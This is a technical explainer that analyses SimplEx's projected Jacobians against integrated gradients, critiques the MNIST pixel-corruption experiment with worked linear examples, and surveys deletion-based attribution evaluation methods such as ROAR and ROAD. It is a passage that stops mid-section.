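Integrated gradients require a choice of class. Sundararajan and colleagues explain the highest-scoring class in their image examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe two usual choices, the true label and the class with the highest predicted probability. The choice is harder for a mixture because the corpus image and the test image can have different classes. If a corpus image of a 1 helps to reconstruct a narrow 7, integrated gradients could reasonably explain either the corpus image's score for "1" or its score for "7", and the two explanations can highlight different pixels. Choosing the test image's class makes the integrated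 gradients depend on the test image, but only through its class, so each corpus image has at most ten sets of pixel scores, one for each digit. Crabbé and colleagues do not name the class when they describe the integrated gradients in their pixel-corruption test.

Instead of picking a single class, a user could also weight the feature scores for each class by its predicted probability, as Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest. Integrated gradients are linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of their scores. One run on the combined function is therefore enough, instead of ten separate runs.

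Even so, no fixed linear combination of class scores can generally replace s. The ten output weight vectors span at most ten of the 50 latent dimensions, and any combination of them stays within that subspace. The shift h − h₀ usually has a component orthogonal to that subspace. Integrated gradients of class scores do not reflect movement along this component, because it does not change the scores.

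### Explaining a class score or a reconstruction

Integrated gradients are the natural choice for someone who wants to know where a prediction comes from, and they combine well with SimplEx's weights. The weighted integrated Jacobians add up to ĥ − h₀. Applying the output layer to both sides gives

Σₖ Σᵢ wₖ IGₖᵢ = l(ĥ) − l(h₀),

so the weighted integrated gradients divide the reconstructed change in the class score among the features of the corpus examples. If the reconstruction is exact, this is also the change in the test example's own score. A doctor who wanted to know why the model gives Joe a high mortality score could multiply Bill's integrated gradients by 0.66 and Max's by 0.34.

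In the small example with two corpus inputs, the reconstruction is exact and the class score rises from 0 to 9. The two methods divide their totals as follows.

| Corpus example | Feature | Integrated gradient | Weighted integrated gradient | Share of the class score | Share of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), weight 0.6 | a | 8 | 4.8 | 53% | 42% |
| (2, 1), weight 0.6 | b | 3 | 1.8 | 20% | 25% |
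| (0, 2), weight 0.4 | a | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| (0, 2), weight 0.4 | b | 6 | 2.4 | 27% | 33% |

The two methods rank the features in the same order here, though the rankings could differ in other cases. The shares differ because the class score weights the first latent coordinate twice as heavily as the second, while s weights it four times as heavily.

Projected Jacobians are better suited to explaining why a mixture resembles the test example inside the network. They can count latent movement that the output layer discards. In the small example, a movement of (1, −2) raises s by 2/17 but leaves the class score unchanged. They can also omit movement that changes the prediction. A movement of (1, −4) is perpendicular to the shift, so it leaves s unchanged, but it lowers the class score by 2.

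The pixel-corruption test in the SimplEx paper measures the corpus residual, a distance in latent space. This distance is closer to what s describes than to a class score, so the projected Jacobian has an advantage. A test that measured how far the corpus images' class scores fall would be a closer match for integrated gradients.

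## How was the pixel-corruption test run, and what did it find?

Crabbé and colleagues tested whether projected Jacobians identify the pixels that matter most for a reconstruction. They blacked out the pixels that the Jacobians ranked highest in every corpus image and measured how much worse the corpus then reconstructed the latent representation of a test image. They repeated this with the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest and compared the results.

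### The procedure

The experiment uses a small convolutional network for MNIST. Two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters, each followed by max-pooling, reduce the 784 pixels to 320 numbers, and another layer reduces these to the 50 numbers of the latent representation. The corpus contains 500 images, half as many as in the MNIST experiment that tested how closely the mixtures fit. Crabbé and colleagues ran the test on 100 other images.

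For each test image, SimplEx first finds the best mixture of corpus representations and records the corpus residual. It then calculates a projected Jacobian for every pixel of every corpus image. The test then blackens the n highest-ranked pixels in each of the 500 images. The encoder computes new representations for the damaged images, and SimplEx measures the residual again. The comparison run is the same except that it ranks pixels by integrated gradients. The axis of the published figure shows n values of 1, 5, 10 and 50, or between 0.13% and 6.4% of an image's pixels.

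Black is also the baseline input for MNIST, so corrupting a pixel returns it to its value at the start of the integration line. Blacking out a background pixel changes nothing because it is already black.

The test blacks out the n highest-scoring pixels in each corpus image, so the result depends only on how each method ranks the pixels within an image. If three pixels score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under one method and 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 under another, the test blacks out the same pixels in the same order for both. It therefore doesn't check the sizes of the scores, or the mixture weights that turn them into shares of the whole reconstruction.

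Because projected Jacobians depend on the test image, they produce 100 different corrupted corpora for each n. Integrated gradients produce only one if they explain each corpus image's own class, and at most ten if they explain the test image's class.

### Measuring the damage

The metric is the increase in the corpus residual:

δ(h) = r′(h) − r(h),

where r(h) is the residual with the original corpus and r′(h) is the residual with the corrupted one. A higher value means that the blacked-out pixels mattered more for approximating h.

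Because Crabbé and colleagues define the residual by the closest mixture, SimplEx has to fit the weights again after the corruption.

For example, let the corpus representations be (4, 0) and (0, 4), and let the test representation be (2, 2). Equal weights reproduce it exactly, so the original residual is 0. Suppose blacking out some pixels moves the first corpus representation to (2, 0). With the old weights, the mixture is now (1, 2), at a distance of 1 from the test representation. But weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the closest possible mixture, (1.2, 1.6), which is 0.894 away, so δ is 0.894.

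Refitting can never make the residual larger, since the old weights are still available, but it can completely hide the effect of the corruption. For example, a third corpus image might have the representation (5, 5), both before and after its top pixels are blacked out, and zero weight in the original mixture. After the first representation has moved to (2, 0), weights of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 reproduce (2, 2) exactly, so δ is 0, although the original mixture has moved by one unit.

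Corrupting all 500 images, not only the few that contribute to the mixture, makes sense because SimplEx could otherwise switch to the intact ones. Keeping the weights fixed would instead measure how much the pixels contribute to the particular mixture a user sees. That is arguably closer to what the feature scores explain, and reporting both versions would have been useful.

Refitting cannot repair every kind of damage. Consider how far each corpus representation lies along the shift from h₀ to h, as a fraction of that shift. A mixture's fraction is the weighted average of its members' fractions, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If no corrupted corpus image gets further than a fraction q, with q below 1, every mixture falls short by at least the remaining 1 − q, and therefore

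r′(h) ≥ (1 − q) ‖h − h₀‖.

If the baseline has the representation (0, 0), and the corruption moves both corpus representations in the example halfway towards it, they end up at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each covers half of the shift from the baseline to (2, 2), which is 2.83 units long. The residual is therefore at least 1.41, and the best mixture, (1, 1), reaches that minimum.

The projected Jacobians of a corpus image sum to the fraction of the shift that the image covers, so blacking out the pixels with the highest scores is a direct but approximate way to reduce that fraction. Blacking out the pixels that raise a class score may not reduce it.

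The metric δ can also be negative, because corruption can reduce the residual. Suppose the original corpus representations are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the test representation is (1, 1), which lies outside the line between them. The closest mixture is (2, 2), which is 1.414 away. If corruption moves the first corpus representation to (2, 0), the closest mixture becomes (1.4, 1.2), which is only 0.447 away, so δ is −0.967. δ can't fall below −r(h), so it can't be negative if the original reconstruction is exact and r(h) is zero. The MNIST reconstructions are close but not perfect, so small negative values are possible.

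Numerical error also arises because the search for the weights may stop slightly short of the true minimum. The errors in the two residuals may not cancel when one residual is subtracted from the other.

### What the test found

Crabbé and colleagues report that, for small numbers of pixels, blacking out those with the highest projected Jacobians increased the residual more than blacking out those ranked highest by integrated gradients. With more pixels the two methods became equivalent, as one would expect if both eventually erase most of the digit. The researchers conclude that projected Jacobians are better suited to measuring feature importance in a latent-space reconstruction.

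Box plots show the median and spread of these results over the 100 test images. The text does not include the medians or the value of n at which the methods become equivalent, so it establishes the direction of the difference but not its size.

The figure's scale is puzzling. Its vertical axis runs from 0 to 25, which suggests that the residual rose by more than 20 for at least some test images. In the earlier experiment on how closely the mixtures fit MNIST representations, Crabbé and colleagues plotted average latent errors on an axis marked only from 0.2 to 0.6. Together with that experiment's R² scores, these errors imply that a typical representation was very roughly two units from the average one. A residual can't exceed the distance from h to the nearest corrupted corpus representation, so an increase of 20 would mean that the representations of all 500 corrupted images were more than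 20 units from h, which is hard to imagine in a latent space only a few units wide.

One possible explanation is that the two experiments used differently trained networks. In the earlier experiment, Crabbé and colleagues trained the MNIST network with strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, because one of their comparison methods required it. This reduced its accuracy from more than 99% to between 94% and 96%. They switched weight decay off for the tests that detected British patients and handwritten letters. They describe the corruption test as using the same setting as the earlier experiment, but a network without weight decay could have much longer latent vectors and would fit the figure better. Another possibility is that the plotted quantity is not exactly the distance defined in the text, for example because the errors were left squared.

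An increase of 5 would be serious for a test representation 5 units from the baseline but minor for one 100 units away. Doubling every latent coordinate and halving the output weights would also double every δ without changing any prediction. Dividing each increase by ‖h − h₀‖ would remove this dependence on scale and make test images easier to compare.

### Choices that could change the comparison

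Crabbé and colleagues do not say which class score they used integrated gradients to explain. When a corpus image shows a different digit from the test image, it could be the score for either image's class. If the ten digits are about equally common, the choice could affect about 450 of the 500 corpus images.

The second option seems fairer because it makes the integrated gradients scores depend at least partly on the test image. If the experiment used each corpus image's own class instead, projected Jacobians could have done better partly because their scores depend on the test image and the integrated gradients scores do not.

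Crabbé and colleagues also don't say whether they ranked pixels by signed score or by absolute size, only that they selected the "most important" ones. Suppose three pixels have projected Jacobians of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.6. A signed ranking starts with the 0.5 pixel, while a ranking by size starts with the −0.6 pixel. But the −0.6 pixel moves the representation away from the test example, so blacking it out could well improve the reconstruction. Since the aim is to make the reconstruction worse, a signed ranking is the more natural choice.

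The same question applies to integrated gradients, where a negative score means that a pixel lowers the chosen class score. Ranking by size could therefore hurt both methods, though not necessarily by the same amount. Crabbé's published instructions for repeating the experiment consist of one command that runs "jacobian_corruption". They don't include the class or the treatment of signs, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check both in the code before interpreting the result.

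### How much support the result gives

The instructions also suggest that the figure comes from a single run. Crabbé tells users to run the script ten times with different settings for the MNIST experiments on reconstruction quality and on detecting letters, and five times for the comparison with influence functions, but lists no repeat runs for the corruption test. The 100 test images therefore probably share one trained network and one corpus. The box plots show how the result varies between test images, but a different network or corpus might give a larger or smaller gap.

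Crabbé and colleagues state that they replicated all their experiments on different machines, and they thank a colleague, Bogdan Cebere, for doing so. This makes it less likely that the findings result from one computer's setup. However, they do not report what the replications found or whether new networks and corpora were used, so it is hard to know how much the replications add.

They also call the effect of the projected Jacobians "significantly more impactful" when few pixels are corrupted, but report no statistical test. A paired test would suit the data, because both methods corrupt the corpus for the same 100 test images. Box plots don't show this pairing. Suppose the residual rises by 1, 5 and 9 for three test images under one method and by 0.8, 4.8 and 8.8 under the other. The two boxes would almost coincide, although the first method raised the residual more for every image.

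A simple test would be to count the images for which projected Jacobians do more damage than integrated gradients. If the methods were equally good, a split of at least 61 to 39 in either direction would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Even a clear win would apply only to new test images for the same network and corpus. To support the claim that the methods become equivalent, a different analysis would have to set a difference small enough to ignore and show that the true difference is probably smaller, which would be stronger evidence than two box plots that look alike.

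The test also lacks a control that corrupts randomly chosen pixels. The comparison with integrated gradients indicates which ranking does more damage, but not whether either does much more than random selection would. The control should choose only from pixels that are not already black, because otherwise almost any method would look good by comparison.

The experiment covers one dataset and one architecture, and integrated gradients are the only comparison method. Crabbé and colleagues could have run a similar test on the prostate cancer model by resetting each patient's highest-ranked features to the average values used as its baseline. This would have been useful because a patient's age or tumour stage is much easier to interpret than a single pixel, and doctors are among the intended users of SimplEx.

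Given these limits, it is too strong to say that the experiment "demonstrates" that projected Jacobians are more suitable. It gives some evidence that they are better at finding a few pixels that matter for reconstruction in this MNIST network. This is to be expected, since the metric is closer to what projected Jacobians measure than to a class score. The test was still worth running because it could have failed. The scores come from averages along a line from a black image, and interactions between pixels could have made them a poor guide to what happens when only a few pixels turn black.

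Someone who wants to know the five most important pixels of a corpus image has some reason to prefer projected Jacobians over integrated gradients. For the 50 highest-ranked pixels, the choice may make little difference to the reconstruction, although the two methods could still highlight different parts of the digit.

A more convincing version of the experiment would be fairly easy to run, since MNIST is public and the network is small. Researchers would train several networks, draw a new corpus for each, and include random non-black pixels as a control. They would also give integrated gradients the test image's class and report the difference between the methods for each test image, with both the refitted and the original weights.

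## When do the two methods rank features differently?

For a given corpus image, both methods start from the same integrated Jacobians. Each then scores a feature by measuring its movement in latent space along a single direction. Crabbé and colleagues do not analyse when the two directions lead to different rankings, but this can be worked out from their definitions.

Let jᵢ be the integrated Jacobian of feature i in one corpus example, and let u be the list of output weights for the class that integrated gradients explain. The two scores are then

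IGᵢ = u · jᵢ and pᵢ = (h − h₀) · jᵢ / ‖h − h₀‖².

Dividing by ‖h − h₀‖² scales every feature's score by the same factor, so it cannot change the ranking. The ranking depends only on the directions of u and h − h₀.

### When the rankings must agree

The two rankings are identical when u is a positive multiple of the shift, u = c(h − h₀) with c > 0, because every integrated gradient is then the projected Jacobian times the same positive number, c‖h − h₀‖².

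The rankings must also agree if only the components of u and h − h₀ inside the span of the movements jᵢ are positive multiples of each other. The span is the part of the latent space that the movements can reach by adding and scaling. It may not be the whole space, and any component of u or h − h₀ perpendicular to it adds nothing to any of the scores. If the components inside the span are negative multiples of each other, one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

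If neither is the case, some movements in the span raise the class score while pointing against the shift. The two methods rank features i and k in opposite orders when jᵢ − jₖ or its negative is such a movement. An image may not contain such a pair, so the rankings can still agree. In the earlier example with two corpus inputs, the output weights (2, 1) and the shift (4, 1) were not proportional, but both methods put the features in the same order.

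The angle θ between the two directions indicates roughly how often two features swap ranks. If jᵢ − jₖ pointed in a random direction, the probability of a swap would be θ/180°. That would be about 7% for the 12.5° angle in the earlier example and 50% for perpendicular directions. The estimate is rough because changes to real pixels do not move the representation in random directions.

Anyone with access to the network can calculate the angle from

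cos θ = (F(x) − F(x₀)) / (‖u‖ ‖h − h₀‖),

where F is the class score, x is the test example and x₀ is the baseline input. The numerator is the amount by which the class score rises from the baseline to the test example. The angle is therefore below 90° only if the test image scores higher for the chosen class than a black image does. This should normally be true of the test image's own class. But suppose the test image is a 7, the corpus image is a 1, and integrated gradients explain the score for "1". The 7 may well score lower for "1" than a black image, and then the angle exceeds 90° and a random pair of pixels is more likely to change places than not. The choice of class, which the paper leaves open, could thus have a large effect on the comparison.

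Other target functions give other directions. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest weighting the feature scores for each class by its predicted probability, which replaces u with an average of all ten lists of output weights, weighted by the same probabilities. Their method for models without labels explains an example's representation by taking its dot product with the representations of other inputs, so the direction is h instead of h − h₀. The two directions are equal if h₀, the baseline's representation, is zero, but a black image usually has a nonzero representation because the encoder's layers add constants.

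### An example with opposite rankings

Consider a linear encoder with three input features and two latent coordinates:

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (3x₁ + x₃, 2x₂ + x₃).

The baseline input is (0, 0, 0), with representation (0, 0). The corpus contains a single example, (1, 1, 1), with representation (4, 3). The test example has the same representation, so the reconstruction is exact. The corpus example always has weight 1, even if the weights are refitted after a deletion. The class score is the second latent coordinate, so u = (0, 1).

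Since the encoder is linear, its derivatives are the same everywhere and no averaging is necessary. The features score as follows.

| Feature | Integrated Jacobian | Projected Jacobian | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0.24 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.28 | 1 |

The projected Jacobian ranks the features 1, 3, 2, and integrated gradients rank them 2, 3, 1. Feature 1 accounts for almost half of the shift, but it moves only the first latent coordinate, which doesn't affect the class score. The angle between (0, 1) and (4, 3) is about 53°, so by the rule of thumb each pair has a 30% chance of switching order, and in this example all three pairs switch.

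The pixel-corruption test deletes the features one after another by resetting them to zero. Each deletion subtracts that feature's integrated Jacobian from the corpus representation. Deleting feature 1, for example, leaves a representation of (1, 3), 3 units from the test representation.

| Order of deletion | Residual after 1, 2 and 3 deletions | Fall in class score after 1, 2 and 3 deletions |
|---|---|---|
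| Projected Jacobian: 1, 3, 2 | 3, 4.12, 5 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Integrated gradients: 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3.16, 5 | 2, 3, 3 |

On the same network and features, projected Jacobians perform better when the test measures the residual, while integrated gradients perform better when it measures the class score.

In a linear encoder, no ranking can do better than integrated gradients on the second comparison. The fall in the class score is the sum of the deleted features' integrated gradients, so deleting the features with the highest scores produces the largest possible fall at every step. Similarly, no ranking can undo more of the shift at any step than projected Jacobians. Their ranking undoes 48%, 76% and 100% of the shift at successive steps, compared with 24%, 52% and 100% for integrated gradients.

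The residual has no such guarantee because it is the length of the combined movement, which includes movement perpendicular to the shift. It is always at least as large as the part along the shift, so projected Jacobians tend to do well on it, but ranking features by that part alone can miss some that would increase the residual more.

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) observe that for any attribution method, one can construct a quality measure that ranks it first. The simplest such measure is how close a set of scores is to the method's own. The class score and the position along the shift are much less artificial, because a user might care about either. But in a linear encoder, the choice between them still determines in advance which method wins.

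### Predictions do not fix the ranking

Two networks that give every input the same class probabilities can still rank features differently by integrated gradients, if the method is applied to the score before the softmax. Suppose the network in the example has a second class with output weights (1, 0). Adding (4, 2) to the weights of both classes raises both scores by the same amount for any input. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same.

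The weights of the first class are now (4, 3), which is the direction of the shift. The integrated gradients become 12, 6 and 7, and they rank the features in the same order as the projected Jacobians. This does not contradict implementation invariance, because the class score has changed. But the usual training loss for a classifier depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine this shared part of the weights. Weight decay would tend to keep the shared part small.

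A user can avoid the problem by computing attributions for the difference between two class scores. In the example, the integrated gradients of this difference (the first score minus the second) are −3, 2 and 0, both before and after the change.

### The projected Jacobian is not always the best order

If the reconstruction is exact and the test deletes only one feature, the residual rises by the length of that feature's integrated Jacobian. In the example, the lengths are 3 for feature 1, 2 for feature 2 and 1.41 for feature 3. Deleting feature 2 therefore raises the residual more than deleting feature 3, although feature 3 has the higher projected Jacobian. Feature 2 moves the representation further, but more of its movement is perpendicular to the projection direction.

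However, ranking by length is not always better when deletions accumulate. Deleting features 1 and 2, which have the longest movements, gives a residual of 3.61. Deleting features 1 and 3, the first two in the projected Jacobian's ranking, gives 4.12. Feature 1 moves the representation 1.8 units in one direction perpendicular to the shift, while features 2 and 3 move it 1.6 and 0.2 units in the opposite direction. Feature 2 therefore cancels most of feature 1's perpendicular movement, and feature 3 cancels little of it. In this example, the projected Jacobian's order is the best of the six possible orders at every step.

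A small change to the example removes this advantage. Let the three integrated Jacobians be (3, 0), (−1, 4) and (2, −1), which still add up to (4, 3). The projected Jacobians are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, which gives the ranking 1, 2, 3. The integrated gradients are 0, 4 and −1, so ranking by signed score gives 2, 1, 3.

| Order of deletion | Residual after 1, 2 and 3 deletions |
|---|---|
| Projected Jacobian: 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4.47, 5 |
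| Integrated gradients, by sign: 2, 1, 3 | 4.12, 4.47, 5 |
| Integrated gradients, by size: 2, 3, 1 | 4.12, 3.16, 5 |

Integrated gradients now do better than the Jacobian method at the first step, even though the test measures the residual, so the MNIST result was not mathematically guaranteed. Ranking features by size instead of sign also makes integrated gradients clearly worse at the second step, where the two methods had tied.

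No deletion order is best at every step in this example. Deleting feature 2 does the most damage of any single deletion, with a residual of 4.12. The most damaging pair is features 1 and 3, with a residual of 5.10, higher than after deleting all three. A ranking that starts with feature 2 can't delete that pair first. If a test checks several values of n, as the MNIST experiment does, there may therefore be no ranking that is best at all of them.

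An inexact reconstruction complicates matters further. If e = h − ĥ is the original error, deleting feature i from a single corpus example changes the squared residual from ‖e‖² to

‖e + jᵢ‖² = ‖e‖² + 2e · jᵢ + ‖jᵢ‖².

If we move the test representation in the first example to (4, 2), the residual starts at 1. Deleting feature 2 then moves the corpus representation two units, from (4, 3) to (4, 1), but the residual stays at 1 because the representation goes from one unit too high to one unit too low.

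These complications suggest searching for a damaging order directly. Zhou and Shah did this for a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. The sentences average 19 words, and 19 words can be ordered in about 10¹⁷ ways, too many to check, so they used a beam search. It first tries each word in the top position and keeps the most promising partial rankings, then tries every remaining word in the next position, and so on.

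One of Zhou and Shah's measures is the average fall in the model's prediction as words are removed in order of importance. The search scored 0.740 on it, compared with 0.682 for LIME (the best existing method they tested), 0.525 for integrated gradients and 0.218 for random scores. Occlusion, which rates each word by the effect of removing it alone, scored only 0.509. They prove that occlusion is optimal for two measures based on single deletions, so its low score confirms that the best order for single deletions can be a poor one for cumulative deletions.

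A similar search on MNIST would show how much room for improvement the projected Jacobian leaves, but it would take far more computation. For a corpus image with 150 non-black pixels, finding the top 50 while keeping ten partial rankings at each step would take about 61,000 encoder evaluations, compared with 200 gradient evaluations for the projected Jacobians. With 500 corpus images, the search would take about 31 million encoder evaluations for each test image. It would still treat the corpus images separately, although the effect of corrupting one image depends on the others because the mixture is refitted.

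The projected Jacobian may also come closer to the best order when many pixels are removed. Suppose removing each of 25 pixels moves the representation one unit along the shift and two units sideways, with all the sideways movements perpendicular to one another. Together, the movements along the shift add up to 25 units, but the sideways movements combine to only 2 × √25 = 10. Refitting the weights may also cancel some of the remaining sideways movement, but not a loss along the shift that affects every corpus image. In a real network, sideways movements may line up more than in this example, in which case length would matter more.

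### Why the gap closes on MNIST

In the MNIST experiment, the methods differed when few pixels were replaced but not when more were. Crabbé and colleagues do not explain this, but it follows partly from their use of black as both the baseline input and the replacement value. Background pixels score zero under both methods and are already black, so only pixels with some ink can affect the result.

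Few of the pixels in an MNIST digit are nonzero. According to *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013), the average is 150, or 19% of the 784. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives an average sparsity of 0.813, ranging from 0.751 to 0.9 across the digits. The paper's formula defines sparsity as the share of nonzero pixels, but in its text a high value indicates a large background. Only the second reading fits the count of 150. Under that reading, the average is about 147 nonzero pixels, ranging from 78 for the digit with the fewest, presumably the 1, to 195 for the digit with the most.

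Suppose the test ranks pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Inked pixels then come before the background, apart from any that happen to score exactly zero. Once n reaches the number of inked pixels in an image, both methods have turned it completely black. If this happens to all 500 corpus images, every corrupted representation equals h₀ and every mixture does too. The increase in the residual is then

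δ(h) = ‖h − h₀‖ − r(h)

for both methods. Even a random ranking of the inked pixels would give the same result. The three-feature example shows this on a small scale, since every order ends with a residual of 5.

This guarantees that the methods eventually converge, but not that they do so by n = 50, the largest number in the published figure. Fifty pixels are only a third of the ink in an average digit, so the two methods could each black out 50 pixels with none in common. The selections must overlap only in thin digits, such as one with 78 inked pixels, where two selections of 50 share at least 22. Refitting also allows SimplEx to shift weight towards corpus images that have kept more of their ink, such as a digit with 195 inked pixels, which loses only about a quarter of them.

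Something else must therefore bring the methods together earlier. One likely factor is that both have to choose from the pixels that move the representation at all. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

|IGᵢ| ≤ ‖u‖ ‖jᵢ‖ and |pᵢ| ≤ ‖jᵢ‖ / ‖h − h₀‖.

A pixel with a very short integrated Jacobian scores close to zero under both methods, whatever the directions of u and h − h₀. If 80 pixels in an image cause nearly all the movement, and both methods select their top n pixels from these, the two selections may share no pixels at n = 5 but must share at least 20 at n = 50. The selections can therefore become more alike as n grows, long before the whole image is black.

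Diminishing returns may also contribute. When Crabbé and van der Schaar later perturbed pixels in order of importance for a representation, the first few had a sharp effect. If the first ten or twenty deletions already move the corpus representations far from h, later ones may move them little further, and a method that chose worse pixels at first can catch up.

If pixels are ranked by signed score instead, the background pixels, which score zero, fall in the middle. The test first blacks out the inked pixels with positive scores, then the background, and finally the inked pixels with negative scores. If half of an average digit's 150 inked pixels score positively, the first 75 deletions remove them, the next 634 have no effect, and the last 75 remove the rest. During the middle 634 deletions, the two methods may have removed different inked pixels, since a pixel can have a positive score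 under one and a negative score under the other.

The two rankings differ in the second version of the three-feature example if we add many background pixels. All three features have positive projected Jacobians, so the Jacobian ranking removes all the ink in three deletions and the residual reaches 5. Only feature 2 has a positive integrated gradient, so the integrated-gradients ranking deletes it first. The residual is then 4.12 and can stay there through hundreds of background deletions. Feature 1 has an integrated gradient of zero, as the background pixels do, so its place among them depends on how the software breaks ties. Feature 3 comes last because its integrated gradient is negative.

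With signed scores, the two methods could also converge at n = 50 because the Jacobian method runs out of inked pixels with positive scores. A thin digit with 78 inked pixels might have only 40 with positive projected Jacobians. The Jacobian method's last ten deletions would then fall on the background and have no effect, while integrated gradients might still have positive pixels to remove and could close the gap. Counting the inked pixels that each method removes, and how many the two methods share, would help distinguish these explanations.

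## How far can a pixel-corruption test be trusted?

Crabbé and colleagues applied a common test for explanations of class scores to a corpus residual. Researchers had already found serious problems with such tests and have since found more. Some of these problems apply to the SimplEx experiment, but others matter less for images that are mostly black.

### From pixel flipping to deletion curves

Bach and colleagues introduced pixel flipping in 2015 together with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score backwards through its layers. They flipped pixels in binary images between black and white. If the attribution scores are right, flipping the highest-ranked pixels should quickly lower the network's score for the class.

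A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced 9 × 9 regions with random colours, starting with the most relevant region. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = the average over all images of (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L,

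where f is the class score and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. If the score falls from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the area is (0 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.37. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP had the largest area on all three. A comparison method based on plain gradients did worse than a random ranking on one collection, whose images differed from those in the network's training data.

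*RISE* (2018) popularised two curves. The deletion curve tracks the class probability as pixels are removed, and the insertion curve tracks it as pixels are added. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts at the original image, whereas insertion starts at an arbitrary image, such as a black one, that is far from anything the user wants to explain. The SimplEx experiment amounts to the start of a deletion curve, with the corpus residual in place of the class probability.

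### Lost information or a strange image?

If a network was trained only on intact photographs, its class score may fall when pixels are removed because the corrupted image is unlike anything in its training data. A fall in the score therefore does not by itself show that the missing pixels were important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still in the damaged images, but the original network could not use it.

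Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12.

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. They repeated the training five times for each setting. Integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking on all three of their datasets, whether they replaced 10% or 90% of the pixels, although the same scores had seemed to work without retraining.

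Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining means the test no longer measures the network that the scores explain. The new network can learn to use pixels that the original did not. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network relied on only one, removing that pixel may not reduce the new network's performance at all.

### Information in the shape of the holes

The holes left by removed pixels can also reveal the correct answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, so the test removes pixels on that side. A retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the test gives the good method a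 poor score.

This happens with real images too. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the removed pixels. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They address this by making the missing pixels hard to detect. They estimate each one from its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each, and add a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. They call this test, which involves no retraining, RemOve And Debias (ROAD).

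One study compared the rankings of eight attribution methods under different versions of the pixel-corruption test, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Versions compared | Fixed replacement value | Estimate from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
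| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When corrupted pixels were replaced with a fixed value, different test procedures produced rankings with almost nothing in common. Retraining the model made little difference when the pixel values were estimated instead, so Rong and colleagues leave it out. This reduced the time for testing one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

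However, agreement between tests does not show that they are right, because they can share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a map more informative about how the network works. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Song and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the removed regions, since the tests remove compact patches when the maps are blurred, rather than scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

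In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) try to keep the benefit of retraining without letting the network learn from the holes. They fine-tune a copy of the network on images with randomly chosen holes. Because these holes don't depend on any attribution method, the same copy can be used to test every method. The test then removes no larger a share of the image than was removed during fine-tuning.

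The test was checked on six versions of an existing attribution method's scores, each with more random noise than the last, so their correct order was known. For one gradient-based method on the CIFAR-100 photographs, the test recovered this order perfectly, while plain deletion and ROAR reached correlations of 0.68 and 0.66. For Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heat maps, the test reached only 0.60, but plain deletion and ROAR scored −0.81 and −0.99, meaning they tended to rank noisier versions higher. These are strong results against the older tests, but recognising added noise is probably easier than separating two competent methods, which is what comparing projected Jacobians with integrated gradients requires.

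### The replacement value and the deletion order

Even without retraining, a researcher must choose what to replace pixels with and whether to delete the highest- or lowest-ranked ones first. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tried 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five kinds of replacement, four patch sizes and two networks. The replacements ranged from the average colour to patches generated by a diffusion model.

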